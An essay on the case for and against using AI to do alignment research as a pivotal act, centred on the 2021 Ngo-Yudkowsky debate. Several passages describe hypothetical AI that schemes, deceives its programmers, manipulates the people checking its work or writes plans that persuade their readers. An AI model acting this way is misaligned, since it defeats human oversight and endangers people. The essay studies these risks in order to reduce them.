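# Using AI to do alignment research faster than humans can: the case for and against it as a pivotal capability

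## The alignment problem, pivotal acts and the value of faster research

Alignment research studies how to get an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its developers or users intend, whereas capability research makes AI systems more powerful. One proposal for keeping alignment from falling behind is to give the research to AI systems, which might do it faster than humans can. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised the idea in September 2021 in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They were discussing pivotal acts, Yudkowsky's term for actions that decisively improve the odds of a good long-term outcome from advanced AI. Yudkowsky objected that a system able to do alignment research faster than humans would be among the most dangerous to build.

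### What alignment research has to solve

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard way of training AI on human feedback, defined an aligned AI on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. Under this definition, an AI that botches a request because it misunderstood it is incompetent rather than misaligned. A misaligned AI may be very competent but is trying to do something else.

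In rough outline, training on human feedback starts with people comparing or rating an AI's answers. A separate program learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the AI towards answers that the program scores highly. The method rewards answers that look right to the raters, so it rewards right answers only as long as the raters can tell them from answers that just look right.

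In an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* (2018), Christiano described the point where people can no longer judge an AI's work. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Its overseers can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand and give up much of what the AI could do for them. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that try to avoid this choice by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

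Scheming is a worse problem than honest error. A scheming AI secretly pursues an objective and behaves well in training because good behaviour serves that objective. *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster, describes a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is in order to deceive its programmers. If, as he roughly guesses, this behaviour appears about midway among the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), then about half of them will first appear after it does, when researchers may already be studying systems that deceive them.

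The full alignment problem is to align AI of any capability, up to far beyond human level. Aligning a limited system, such as a present-day chatbot or a future AI that its makers confine to one task, is a smaller problem. Yudkowsky would settle for an AI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, even if it does not share human values exactly. He thinks current methods are not on course to achieve even that.

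The case for faster alignment research rests on a deadline. In the published transcript of his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky supposes that, at best, only a few developers will have artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broadly human-level ability or better) for between three months and two years, before too many have it for all of them to hold back. *AGI Ruin* adds that developers must get alignment right on the first try with a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. On this view, people lack the necessary knowledge, so anything that compressed a century of research into the time available would be very valuable.

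### The guarded definition

Yudkowsky wrote up the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. His article defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which in practice means events that ensure humanity wins or make a win much more likely.

He calls it a guarded term, one that people should take care not to stretch. He expected that people who learned their favourite project mattered less than they had hoped would then find a chain of steps by which it might still be relevant. His example is an AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only prove theorems chosen in advance, with a machine checking each proof and then discarding it. Such an AI would advance mathematics, which is useful in alignment research, but this would be one contribution among many, and the basic situation in AI development would not change.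 Arbital's list of events that fall short includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis. The article notes that a cure for cancer would be good in itself but would not resolve the alignment problem, and the same is true of proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, whereas one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". This is a severe standard, since adding one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival would ordinarily count as an enormous gain. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would need the category if they could put solid numbers on each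 intervention. Under this definition, speeding up alignment research is pivotal only if it greatly improves the odds of a good outcome.

Until November 2021, the term "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, such as an AI taking over the universe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI then revised the page defining the term, with Yudkowsky's agreement. He did so because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, so the question of how hard pivotal acts are had two very different answers. "Pivotal act" now refers only to good events, "existential catastrophe" refers to bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

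### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed

The Arbital example closest to automated alignment research (alignment research in which AI systems do much or all of the work) involves uploads, which are human minds running as computer simulations. In this example, an AI can build molecular machinery but may not model human minds in any detail. Its operators have it build a device that scans and simulates brains, which they use to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

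Fifty uploads running 10,000 times faster than humans would do 500,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year. Each would live through a year in about 53 minutes and a century in under four days. Over three months, the short end of Yudkowsky's window, each would have 2,500 years to think. The total understates the gain. Half a million ordinary researchers would also do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year, but unlike the uploads, none of them could spend ten years on a result and then another ten building on it. The uploads would also have time to check their work.

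Arbital says that uploading researchers would not in itself save the world, since they would still have to solve the alignment problem. *AGI Ruin* suggests one reason they might fail: Yudkowsky's estimate that a hundred years would be enough assumes unlimited retries. Faster thought would give the researchers more time to think, but they would still have to succeed on the first dangerous try, and experiments that depend on the outside world would not speed up.

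An act can be pivotal and still leave the outcome open. The upload counts as pivotal because it greatly changes the researchers' position. Before it, they are racing everyone else at equal speed. Afterwards, they have practically unlimited time, which changes their best strategy. The uploads also depend entirely on the AI, so they are not just one contribution to a common pool.

The uploads in the example are easier to trust than the AI systems in the real proposal. Uploads are people, and anyone who trusted the fifty before they were scanned has some reason to trust them afterwards, provided the scan is faithful. The AI in the example solves an engineering problem and leaves the thinking about alignment to humans, whereas AI systems that did the research would have to do that thinking themselves.

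### Preventative and constructive acts

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run large AI systems. He does not recommend this, but uses it to convey how much power a pivotal act would take. Such acts are preventative because they stop others from building dangerous AI. Constructive acts make aligned superintelligence possible. They include uploading researchers, enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone alive today, and speeding up alignment research.

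A preventative act is of little use unless a constructive one follows it. Raemon (2022) complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people had begun to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a six-year delay is enough if a second plan succeeds in that time; otherwise the delay has to last until the full alignment problem is solved.

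Constructive acts have the opposite weakness, because a careless developer can ignore even a finished theory of alignment. Yudkowsky's usual objection to safe, modest uses of AI is that they would not stop Facebook AI Research, his stand-in for the careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later.

A pivotal capability is an AI ability that would make a pivotal act possible. An impressive capability may not enable any such act. Issa Rice's wiki entry *Pivotal act* gives the example of an AI that makes dramatic progress in proving theorems, when it is unclear how anyone could use the theorems to secure the future. Yudkowsky drew a similar line in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), a written exchange with Ngo. He was comfortable with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but he put designing nanomachinery in a different class of difficulty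 and saw a path to pivotal impact only in the nanomachinery case.

The ideal would be an AI that can do one pivotal task and is safer to build because it cannot do others. Arbital describes finding such a task as the central problem for limited AI, and a hard one because most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities. Google Maps is safe, for example, but nobody can use it to perform a pivotal act. By 2022 Yudkowsky went further, claiming that no weak pivotal act exists because any AI powerful enough to stop every other AGI project is too powerful for its limitations alone to make it safe.

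His argument there concerns preventative acts. A further question, separability, is whether an AI could be good at alignment research without the general abilities that make AI dangerous.

### Critch's objection to planning for a single act

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky about weak pivotal acts but draws a different lesson. He argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that if no single actor can safely change the world's course, no single actor should plan to. Such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to burn everyone else's GPUs frightens its competitors, who become more desperate to build powerful AI first. It must also hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive then has to worry that one of them will leave with a copy of the AI and use it against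 the company.

Critch still wants the large change of course, but through a pivotal process, in which many institutions each bring about a part of it. He sketches an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters, which would disable any hardware that appeared to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts. He thinks the process would be safer because it would proceed piecemeal and cause less alarm. He grants that the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict that it would succeed.

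Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the emitters and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. Bensinger was willing to accept a pivotal process if it turned out to be the best option, but he objected to ruling out pivotal acts in advance. He expected something local and discrete to be necessary. He also thought that extra layers and actors would hide the flaws in whatever step the plan depended on, and that committees would slow down the most careful projects while the careless ones carried on.

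A critic in the comments on Raemon's post went further and wanted to drop the concept of a pivotal act. The critic argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe through many layers of defence, whereas looking for a pivotal act encourages people to hunt for a single heroic intervention. Defenders of the term answered that a general rule about complex systems cannot show whether AGI is an exception to it.

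Critch's argument is persuasive against coercive acts but much less so against alignment research, which a company can do without touching anyone else's hardware. Yudkowsky says that every sufficiently powerful act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable policies. Research is well inside it, which is a large part of its appeal. Research would also probably work more like one of Critch's processes, because other developers would have to adopt the results.

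### Each AI helping to align the next

The idea that AI might help align AI predates the 2021 debate. In ALBA, a scheme Christiano proposed in 2016, a person trains a weak agent by supplying its rewards. Given plenty of time, the person and the agent together make a more capable overseer than the person alone, so they can supply the rewards for a slightly stronger agent. That agent then helps oversee its own successor, and the process repeats. Christiano (2017) explained in slides that he wanted an aligned version of whatever kind of AI actually works, because without one, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence.

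Critics doubted that an AI would stay aligned as it became more capable. A post titled *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* starts from a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. A more powerful agent can bring about circumstances far from ordinary, where it is unclear what being "aligned" would mean. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky raised several difficulties with a later version of the scheme. Christiano accepted them as legitimate, but had no clear sense of why Yudkowsky seemed to think they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

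*Bootstrapped Alignment* (2021), a LessWrong post, discusses using a weaker AI to help design a stronger one, rather than to help supervise it as in ALBA. It starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises for it. The post argues that any method that aligns an AI by optimising some observable sign of alignment will therefore fail if the optimisation is strong enough. This leaves three options: build no AI, which the post considers unrealistic; design an AI that is aligned from the start, perhaps provably, which nobody knows how to do; or build a "weakly" aligned AI, too limited to cause a catastrophe, and use it to work out how to build a strongly aligned one. The post recommends the third option reluctantly, because the weak system might turn out more capable than its makers intended, and they probably would not notice.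 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, later called a similar idea an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), meaning an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning stronger AI.

### Four conditions

Alignment research by AI can be pivotal only if it meets four conditions: the research must be correct, it must come in time, it must come from a system that is itself safe enough, and people must recognise it and use it. None of the writers above lists the conditions in this form, but separating them helps distinguish arguments that are often confused.

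The fifty uploaded researchers do well on time, and tolerably on safety if they are trustworthy, though someone must first build the AI that uploads them. Arbital acknowledges that they might still fail to find a correct solution. An AI doing alignment research starts from a weaker position. It has to be correct about systems more capable than itself, or the full alignment problem remains. Its skills may also speed up capability research, which would leave less time to solve alignment. Its safety depends on separability and on whether it is scheming. Even a sound solution doesn't help if the AI's overseers can't tell it from a plausible wrong one, or if the developer who builds the dangerous system never adopts it.

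## 2021: Ngo proposes alignment research as a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky objects

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated by text chat, while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated and other AI safety researchers read along. The first session was on 5 September 2021, and they later published its log with few edits. Ngo began by agreeing that it seemed very difficult for humans to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the work, so people might never have to face the hardest version of the problem themselves.

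Yudkowsky answered that one of the few developers with AGI would have to use it, within a window of three months to two years, to stop the rest of the world from destroying itself with the same technology. He assumed that this would take superhuman intelligence, because otherwise people could do it already. He therefore wanted to find the pivotal act that was least dangerous and easiest to align while still being powerful enough.

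### The proposal and the first replies

Ngo suggested discussing the pivotal act "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky replied that this seemed to require "extreme levels of alignment" and work in extremely dangerous areas. He said anyone able to do it safely would be wiser to perform some other pivotal act first, using less advanced alignment techniques. Ngo called this a crux, a point on which his view depended.

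Yudkowsky hoped that if humanity survived at all, it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems. He considered this lethally dangerous, but less dangerous than asking it to solve alignment, which seemed to him to require writing AI code and modelling human psychology "in tremendous detail". He did not explain at that point why these tasks were more dangerous, but a system that writes AI code could write its own successor, and one that understands human psychology in detail could manipulate the people checking its work. In the second session, on 8 September, Ngo mentioned using AI to produce arguments compelling enough to make world leaders slow AI development. Yudkowsky called that superhuman manipulation, and just about the worst domain to try to align.

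Ngo asked whether the danger was that humans would find alignment research hard to oversee. To him, it looked more like solving intellectual problems than like achieving outcomes in the world. He did not ask whether all alignment research needs a detailed model of human psychology. Research on the internal workings of neural networks might need a much less detailed model than research on what people value.

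Yudkowsky replied that everything an AI outputs affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task. An intellectual problem becomes dangerous when solving it takes a powerful mind thinking about a subject in which harmful strategies are easy to find. He guessed that the first alignment technique to work in practice, if one ever did, would be 98% keeping the AI away from such subjects and 2% getting it to think about the one dangerous subject it needed without devising a strategy that killed everyone. Alignment research is poorly suited to this approach, since much of it consists of thinking about how AI systems might deceive or escape their overseers.

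On 8 September, Yudkowsky said the only way he could think of for a mind just barely smarter than a human to change the situation was to build a friendly AI, which he had once tried to arrange for people to do. Giving the job to an AI, he said, would be a "full-blown chicken-and-egg" problem, because that AI would already have to be fully aligned. The idea of an alignment MVP assumes instead that the AI needs to be aligned only well enough to do useful research.

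Yudkowsky later asked people not to present any one of these replies as his main argument. He explained that he chooses his arguments to suit each person's sticking points, so the space an argument takes up in the log doesn't show how important it is to his thinking. Refuting one of his replies to Ngo would therefore not necessarily change his conclusion. In response to the request, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, changed "main argument" to "argument in this dialogue" in his summary of the debate for the Alignment Newsletter (2022).

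### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo thought people might build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less "agentic". He used "agentic" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

Yudkowsky replied with an analogy in which driving red cars stands for doing research and driving blue cars stands for taking over the world. He argued that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but could not, with a few alterations, drive blue ones, because whatever patterns training finds for driving red cars will be very close to those for driving blue ones. The system's makers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they cannot keep it from acquiring the ability simply by never showing it one. It could have the ability without any wish to use it.

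The analogy illustrates Yudkowsky's claim but does not support it, since Ngo's point was that research and conquest differ in more than superficial ways. As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains have a visual cortex but no special region for designing cars, and yet people design cars. He also cited GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Years earlier he had argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many domains. GPT-3 then generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had expected, and with a simpler design. Ngo drew a different lesson from GPT-3, which he thought could do a fair amount of reasoning without being very agentic.

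Yudkowsky's explanation was that GPT-3 relied on an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns, whereas human thought uses deep ones. A shallow pattern works on cases much like those in the training data. He suggested testing whether a system has learned only shallow patterns by giving it an example slightly outside that data and seeing whether it fails. He would have liked to predict that GPT-4 might be able to multiply 27 by 18 but not find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. But he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that the two tasks were close together.

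Deep patterns carry over to tasks that look different. Yudkowsky described them in terms of searching for actions whose results will score highly by some standard. He argued that training tends to find such patterns because a hard problem contains many subproblems, and patterns that fit together and work across all of them are easier to find than a separate solution for each.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what theorem-proving and conquest have in common. He argued instead that people who do not know what it takes to prove a theorem will imagine that this ability is more separate from others than it is. Ngo replied that people who do not know the mechanisms behind different abilities also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that anything able to see could also hear.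 Since these biases run in opposite directions, not knowing how intelligence works is no reason to prefer either position.

### The two cases, premise by premise

Neither man set out his case as a list, but both can be reconstructed from the log. Yudkowsky argued roughly as follows:

1. Someone must perform a pivotal act within about two years of the first AGI, and no such act is easy enough for people to perform unaided.
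2. Alignment research that is good enough to be pivotal is extremely hard, so an AI that does it must be a powerful problem-solver.
3. The methods that first produce such an AI will probably do so by finding deep patterns, which work on many tasks besides those in its training.
4. Deep patterns are also what an AI would need to take over the world, so the research AI will have that ability or be close to it.
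5. Its makers must therefore align it before it can safely do the research, and they are not on course to know how.

Premises 3 and 4 describe what happens by default. When Ngo summarised the debate, Yudkowsky repeatedly corrected wording that implied he thought safe designs were impossible. He accepted that someone could in principle build a driver that could handle red cars but was totally incapable of driving blue ones, but he doubted that anyone would learn how before easier methods destroyed the world.

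Ngo's case for the proposal went roughly like this:

1. Humans seek power largely because of how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive in harsh environments and lived in groups that rewarded power. Genes also pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world afresh, which made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been.
2. Evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science, so it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world.
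3. Developers can train AI systems to do research without rewarding them for the other traits that seizing power requires, and the systems will tend to lack traits that bring them no reward.
4. AI systems will therefore probably become far better than humans at research before they become far better at seeking power.
5. In the interval, people can use them to help solve alignment.

Yudkowsky accepted much of the first premise and called the point about genes indisputable. He said evolution's particular pressures were not the only reason humans want power, and Ngo agreed. Yudkowsky said that removing five reasons something might go wrong does little good if two much harder ones remain. He broadly agreed with the second premise, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far anyone could push the science without getting the rest.

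They disagreed more sharply over the third premise. To estimate whether an AI that designs nanosystems would start to model humans, Ngo proposed on 8 September comparing the extra reward it would get for doing so with the reward for simply becoming a better engineer. Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that the resulting abilities also let them build nuclear reactors, even though building reactors had never helped their ancestors have more children. An ability can thus arise as a by-product even if training never rewards it. Ngo thought this happened only because each human generation had to learn new goals, a constraint that need not apply to AI training.

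### An agent that forgets what it is doing

Ngo's most concrete example of a missing trait was long-term memory. He imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It reasons powerfully and is very good at finding patterns in data, but after a week or a month it loses track of what it is doing, much as GPT-3 did in long texts. The agent hasn't been trained in the specific skill of remembering things over a long period.

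Yudkowsky already had a similar precaution on his own list, which was to limit how far back an AI can look, raise the limit slowly, and stop as soon as the AI can solve the problem. He did not think all his precautions together would make a pivotal act safe. An AI can get around a memory limit if past events leave traces in the data it still sees. He also recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained to attend to roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, had later handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension, and Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one. With a hundredfold extension, an agent trained on day-long tasks could stay coherent for more than three months.

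A short memory would also limit the agent's usefulness. Some alignment research may take months of connected thought, and an agent that can manage this no longer has the weakness that was supposed to make it safe. Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened in this way. "If you can save the world using a rock," he said, "I can build you a very safe rock." Ngo acknowledged that he had not been very specific about alignment research, or about pivotal acts in general. This was a gap in his case, because how much memory, planning or knowledge of people the AI needs depends on which research it is supposed to do.

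### A pivotal act made only of theorems

Early in the first session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. It did not. Yudkowsky said that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this would immediately become the obvious research to pursue. He added that he still would not know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

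He illustrated the point with aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Humanity's best plan might then be to build a shallow mind that learned a huge number of proof patterns by practising against itself. Its vast memory and deep search might make up for its lack of understanding. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

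Theorem-proving has two advantages. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so the prover cannot succeed by being persuasive. Part of the search for a proof can also run outside the neural network, in a framework like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, while the network recognises promising patterns. Yudkowsky thought that such a framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. But mathematics still involves goals, since people prove lesser theorems on the way to greater ones. He expected a theorem-prover to become dangerous too at some level of ability, though probably a higher one than for other systems.

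The example narrowed the disagreement. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might greatly surpass humans at some task without being able to take over the world, but he denied that any such task would save the world. Ngo had started with theorem-proving because it was the clearest case, and meant to work up to science, with alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky saw a huge distance between proving theorems and solving alignment, which he said was not a scientific problem except in the sense of having some science in it. He suggested that this might be the real crux, but neither man pursued it that day.

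### Why science is harder to make safe

Ngo and Yudkowsky did discuss why science in general is harder to make safe than theorem-proving. Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict his reasons, and Ngo guessed that one was the need for human judges. People have to understand a scientific result and decide whether to believe it, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor.

Ngo's next guess was that science requires a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky put it slightly differently, saying that a scientist has to make up hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist must model that world. He added that the AI must also design experiments, which requires searching for a set-up whose results will distinguish between competing hypotheses. It is then planning actions for their consequences, as it would in pursuing any other goal in the world.

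Ngo thought that these were matters of degree. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and a file of particle collider results is very different from what a creature with a body sees and hears. An AI might learn to do science from data closer to the collider's and have little idea that it was an AI in training. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only studied observations it had no part in producing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this ability. Ngo added that good science takes much less causal influence on the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky thought the amount of influence mattered less than the underlying machinery. He compared it to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when making one would have been almost as hard as making a million.

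Alignment research does badly on all three counts. People have to judge whether a proposed method works, the hypotheses are about real AI systems and their users, and many of the experiments consist of training AI systems and observing them. Ngo's scientist with little self-awareness is especially poorly suited to this work, because an AI that studies alignment has to learn how developers train, test and correct systems like itself. A purely mathematical theory of alignment would avoid some of these problems, because a computer could check its proofs, but someone would still have to decide whether its assumptions were true of any actual AI.

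### What it means for AI to "help with alignment"

Two months later, the question came up again in a discussion that followed the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate. Shah had written in a draft summary that Yudkowsky considered it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could save the world by doing better alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that it was not even plausible. He argued that such systems are dangerous because of the power of the work they do, however they do it, and that asking for a safely weak system to do work that saves the world is like asking for "nonwet water". He called alignment research an extreme case of this. Ngo objected instead to the word "narrow". He had in mind any system without the combination of intelligence and agency needed to destroy the world, which could include quite general ones, and he noted that humans are general intelligences too.

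Shah wished that the debate had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research, which he considered a major crux. When Yudkowsky asked what this could look like concretely, Shah suggested that AI assistants could examine a neural network and give its parts names that people understand, or rewrite the network as readable code. They could also search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, which developers could then use to test or retrain it.

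Yudkowsky answered that people use the phrase "AIs helping us with alignment" for very different things. He thought an AI that helped with literature reviews would be safe but much too weak to be pivotal, while one smart enough to write the textbook from the future would be pivotal but would kill everyone. He grouped the AI assistants Shah described with the technical tricks that researchers had always planned to try, and he did not expect these to be enough. He said that better tools for reading a network might give stronger evidence that it was planning to kill people, but not a way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that retraining an AI on inputs that made it misbehave was an attempt to change it.

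When someone suggests a modest use of AI, Yudkowsky often asks why people don't start on it now with human workers. He told Shah that if literature reviews could save the world, someone should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on them. Many weak plans fail this test, but it doesn't account for the value of speed and numbers. Nobody could hire enough competent alignment researchers to match the fifty uploads, however much they spent.

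Shah concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how hard it is to align large neural networks, rather than about what the AI assistants would do. That difficulty largely determines how powerful the research AI has to be. If the problem is moderately hard, many limited assistants might be enough to solve it. If it is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, any AI able to solve it would be so capable that people would need the solution before they could safely use the AI.

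### The gap between ordinary people and Einstein

Ngo developed his case in a write-up dated 25 September, on which he and Yudkowsky exchanged comments. He imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed that this species would be better at scientific research than humans. If so, specialised training might make an AI a superb scientist while its general intelligence remained modest.

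A more pointed version appears in a further conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, published in February 2022. It turns on a comparison of Yudkowsky's own, between a "village idiot" and Einstein, who he thinks are usually very close together on the full scale of possible minds. Ngo made three claims:

1. AI will be better than village idiots at scientific research before anyone builds AGI.
2. Village idiots have the core of general intelligence that, according to Yudkowsky, chimpanzees lack.
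3. Since village idiots and Einsteins have such similar brains, it would be surprising if the research ability of narrow AI ran out in the small gap between them.

Ngo was willing to use a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence as the point of comparison instead of the village idiot. He argued that if narrow AI could do better research than that person, there was little reason to expect its research ability to level off just below Einstein's.

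Yudkowsky avoided the coincidence by rejecting the first claim. He suspected that the limits of AI without much general intelligence fell "underneath the village idiot side". Ngo called this a strong prediction. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was better read than most people, but believed it lacked the depth of thought of a person at the 10th percentile.

To test this, Ngo suggested giving such a person an economics textbook for a month and then comparing their answers with GPT-3's on questions such as what inflation is. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He also thought that rearranging other people's sentences about economics had about as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic does. Even an AI that could hold its own against an economics professor would not impress him if it was repeating points it had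 read. Ngo replied that requiring new arguments was a very demanding standard, which many professors might not meet either. Good reviews of an AI's papers would not settle the question for Yudkowsky, because he believed that academic journals already published a great deal of empty work.

Ngo then asked how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky thought that science might never get much beyond its present state. Ngo found it a suspicious coincidence that humans should be so close to the minimum intelligence needed for science. Yudkowsky replied that a species that starts doing science as soon as it can will find it barely possible. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens Ngo's third claim. If science is at the edge of human ability, small differences between people could matter a great deal, and an AI's limits might fall in the gap after all.

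When the conversation turned to nanotechnology, Yudkowsky said that inventing it would mean abandoning old generalisations, finding new ways to represent a problem and working out which questions to ask, all in unfamiliar domains where simulating a billion training examples would be impractical. He asked why an AI able to do all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself. Ngo found the argument fairly persuasive, and it made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in ability. It also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to find clever uses for narrow systems. The argument also applies to alignment research to the extent that it needs new concepts, but applies less to work that consists mainly of running many experiments with a clear measure of success.

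### What each of them predicted

Ngo was frustrated that he could not check Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky had not managed to explain it fully, so Ngo asked for advance predictions, which would help him tell a well-defined idea from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. He compared his theory to probability theory, which nobody expects to predict a new planet as Newton's theory of gravity did. He also refused to describe in detail what he thought current AI lacked, because a correct description might help someone build AGI. This refusal is consistent with his beliefs, but it leaves others little to examine except the forecasts he did make. Several of his and Ngo's forecasts were specific enough to test, and by 2026 there was evidence on some of them.

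| Question | Ngo | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| What will AI do better than humans before it becomes dangerous AGI? | Theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research | Perhaps prove the Riemann hypothesis, but not design nanomachinery |
| Can AI without much general intelligence do better science than a person at the 10th percentile? | Yes | Probably not |
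| Does mathematics need deep thought? | No, shallow methods will be enough, as they were for the board game Go | Less than science does, but perhaps more than Go |
| Will larger versions of GPT-3 write correct scientific papers? | No definite forecast | GPT-4 will not, and a GPT-5 of the same design probably will not |
| How long will AGI stay near human level before it could destroy the world? | No figure, but probably long enough to be useful | Probably less than five years |

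The claim about deep patterns is harder to test than these forecasts. Yudkowsky said that if training produced an AI that could do good science, its makers had probably gone past the point of "safe shallowness". An AI that wrote excellent papers would therefore not refute him, because it might have acquired deep patterns, and with them the dangerous abilities he expects to follow. To decide between his view and Ngo's, researchers would have to find out whether systems that are good at research are also good at things such as deception, long-term planning and evading control, even when nobody has trained them for it.

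Yudkowsky described a result that would prove him wrong. An AI might turn out to be a skilled scientist without thinking deeply, because it could have 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute where a human has one deep thought an hour. He could imagine this happening, but said it would surprise him.

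## 2021 to 2022: Could a system that only writes plans or papers be safe?

An AI that only writes research for people to read seems much safer than one that acts in the world. It runs no laboratory and sends no emails, and its readers can ignore whatever they distrust. Ngo put a version of this idea to Yudkowsky on 8 September 2021, imagining a system that makes much better plans than any human could but only writes them down for humans to look at.

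### The danger in a written plan

Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show people. If it searched possible courses of action and wrote down those that scored highly, he thought that leaving humans to carry them out would add no safety. His example was a superintelligence that designs nanomachines. A laboratory that makes proteins would receive the same DNA sequences whether the system sent them directly or people read them and retyped them into an email.

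Ngo compared the planner to the visual cortex, which recognises objects without choosing its output to bring about some result. He wondered why a system couldn't pick plans in a similar way. He guessed that part of the answer was that developers would have to train the planner on feedback, so it might learn to make plans that people rate highly instead of plans that are good. Yudkowsky thought the danger would remain even if training avoided this mistake. A useful plan leads from the present to a particular outcome, so a system that reliably writes useful plans is selecting them for their consequences, however it works inside.

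To make the point, Yudkowsky described a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind but emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine may well emit designs for them. In his view, the danger comes from effective search, so people who look for an inner drive will be too easily reassured by a system that seems to have none.

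Soares restated the argument in notes dated 12 September. He imagined a plan for founding a technology company that makes its owner rich virtually every time, whatever obstacles arise. Such a plan has to include ways to notice and correct for setbacks, perhaps even superhuman methods for finding a competitor's psychological weak points. It would be alarming whoever wrote it, but Soares added that a plan's power does not determine what goal it serves.

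In November, Shah pressed this point by asking whether he or Soares, if made more intelligent, could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens able to correct it. Soares answered that he could but would not be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger required a badly motivated planner, and Soares largely agreed. Soares would consider the problem mostly solved given a powerful system that only produced plans for reaching a chosen goal while leaving people in control. He thought the hard part was aiming the system at that task.

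Shah then realised that he had misread the original claim. He had taken it to mean that any plan that could be used to build nanosystems is dangerous whatever its source, which he thought obviously false. He now took it to mean that reading a plan adds no safety if a misaligned superintelligence chose it, because the superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced its readers.

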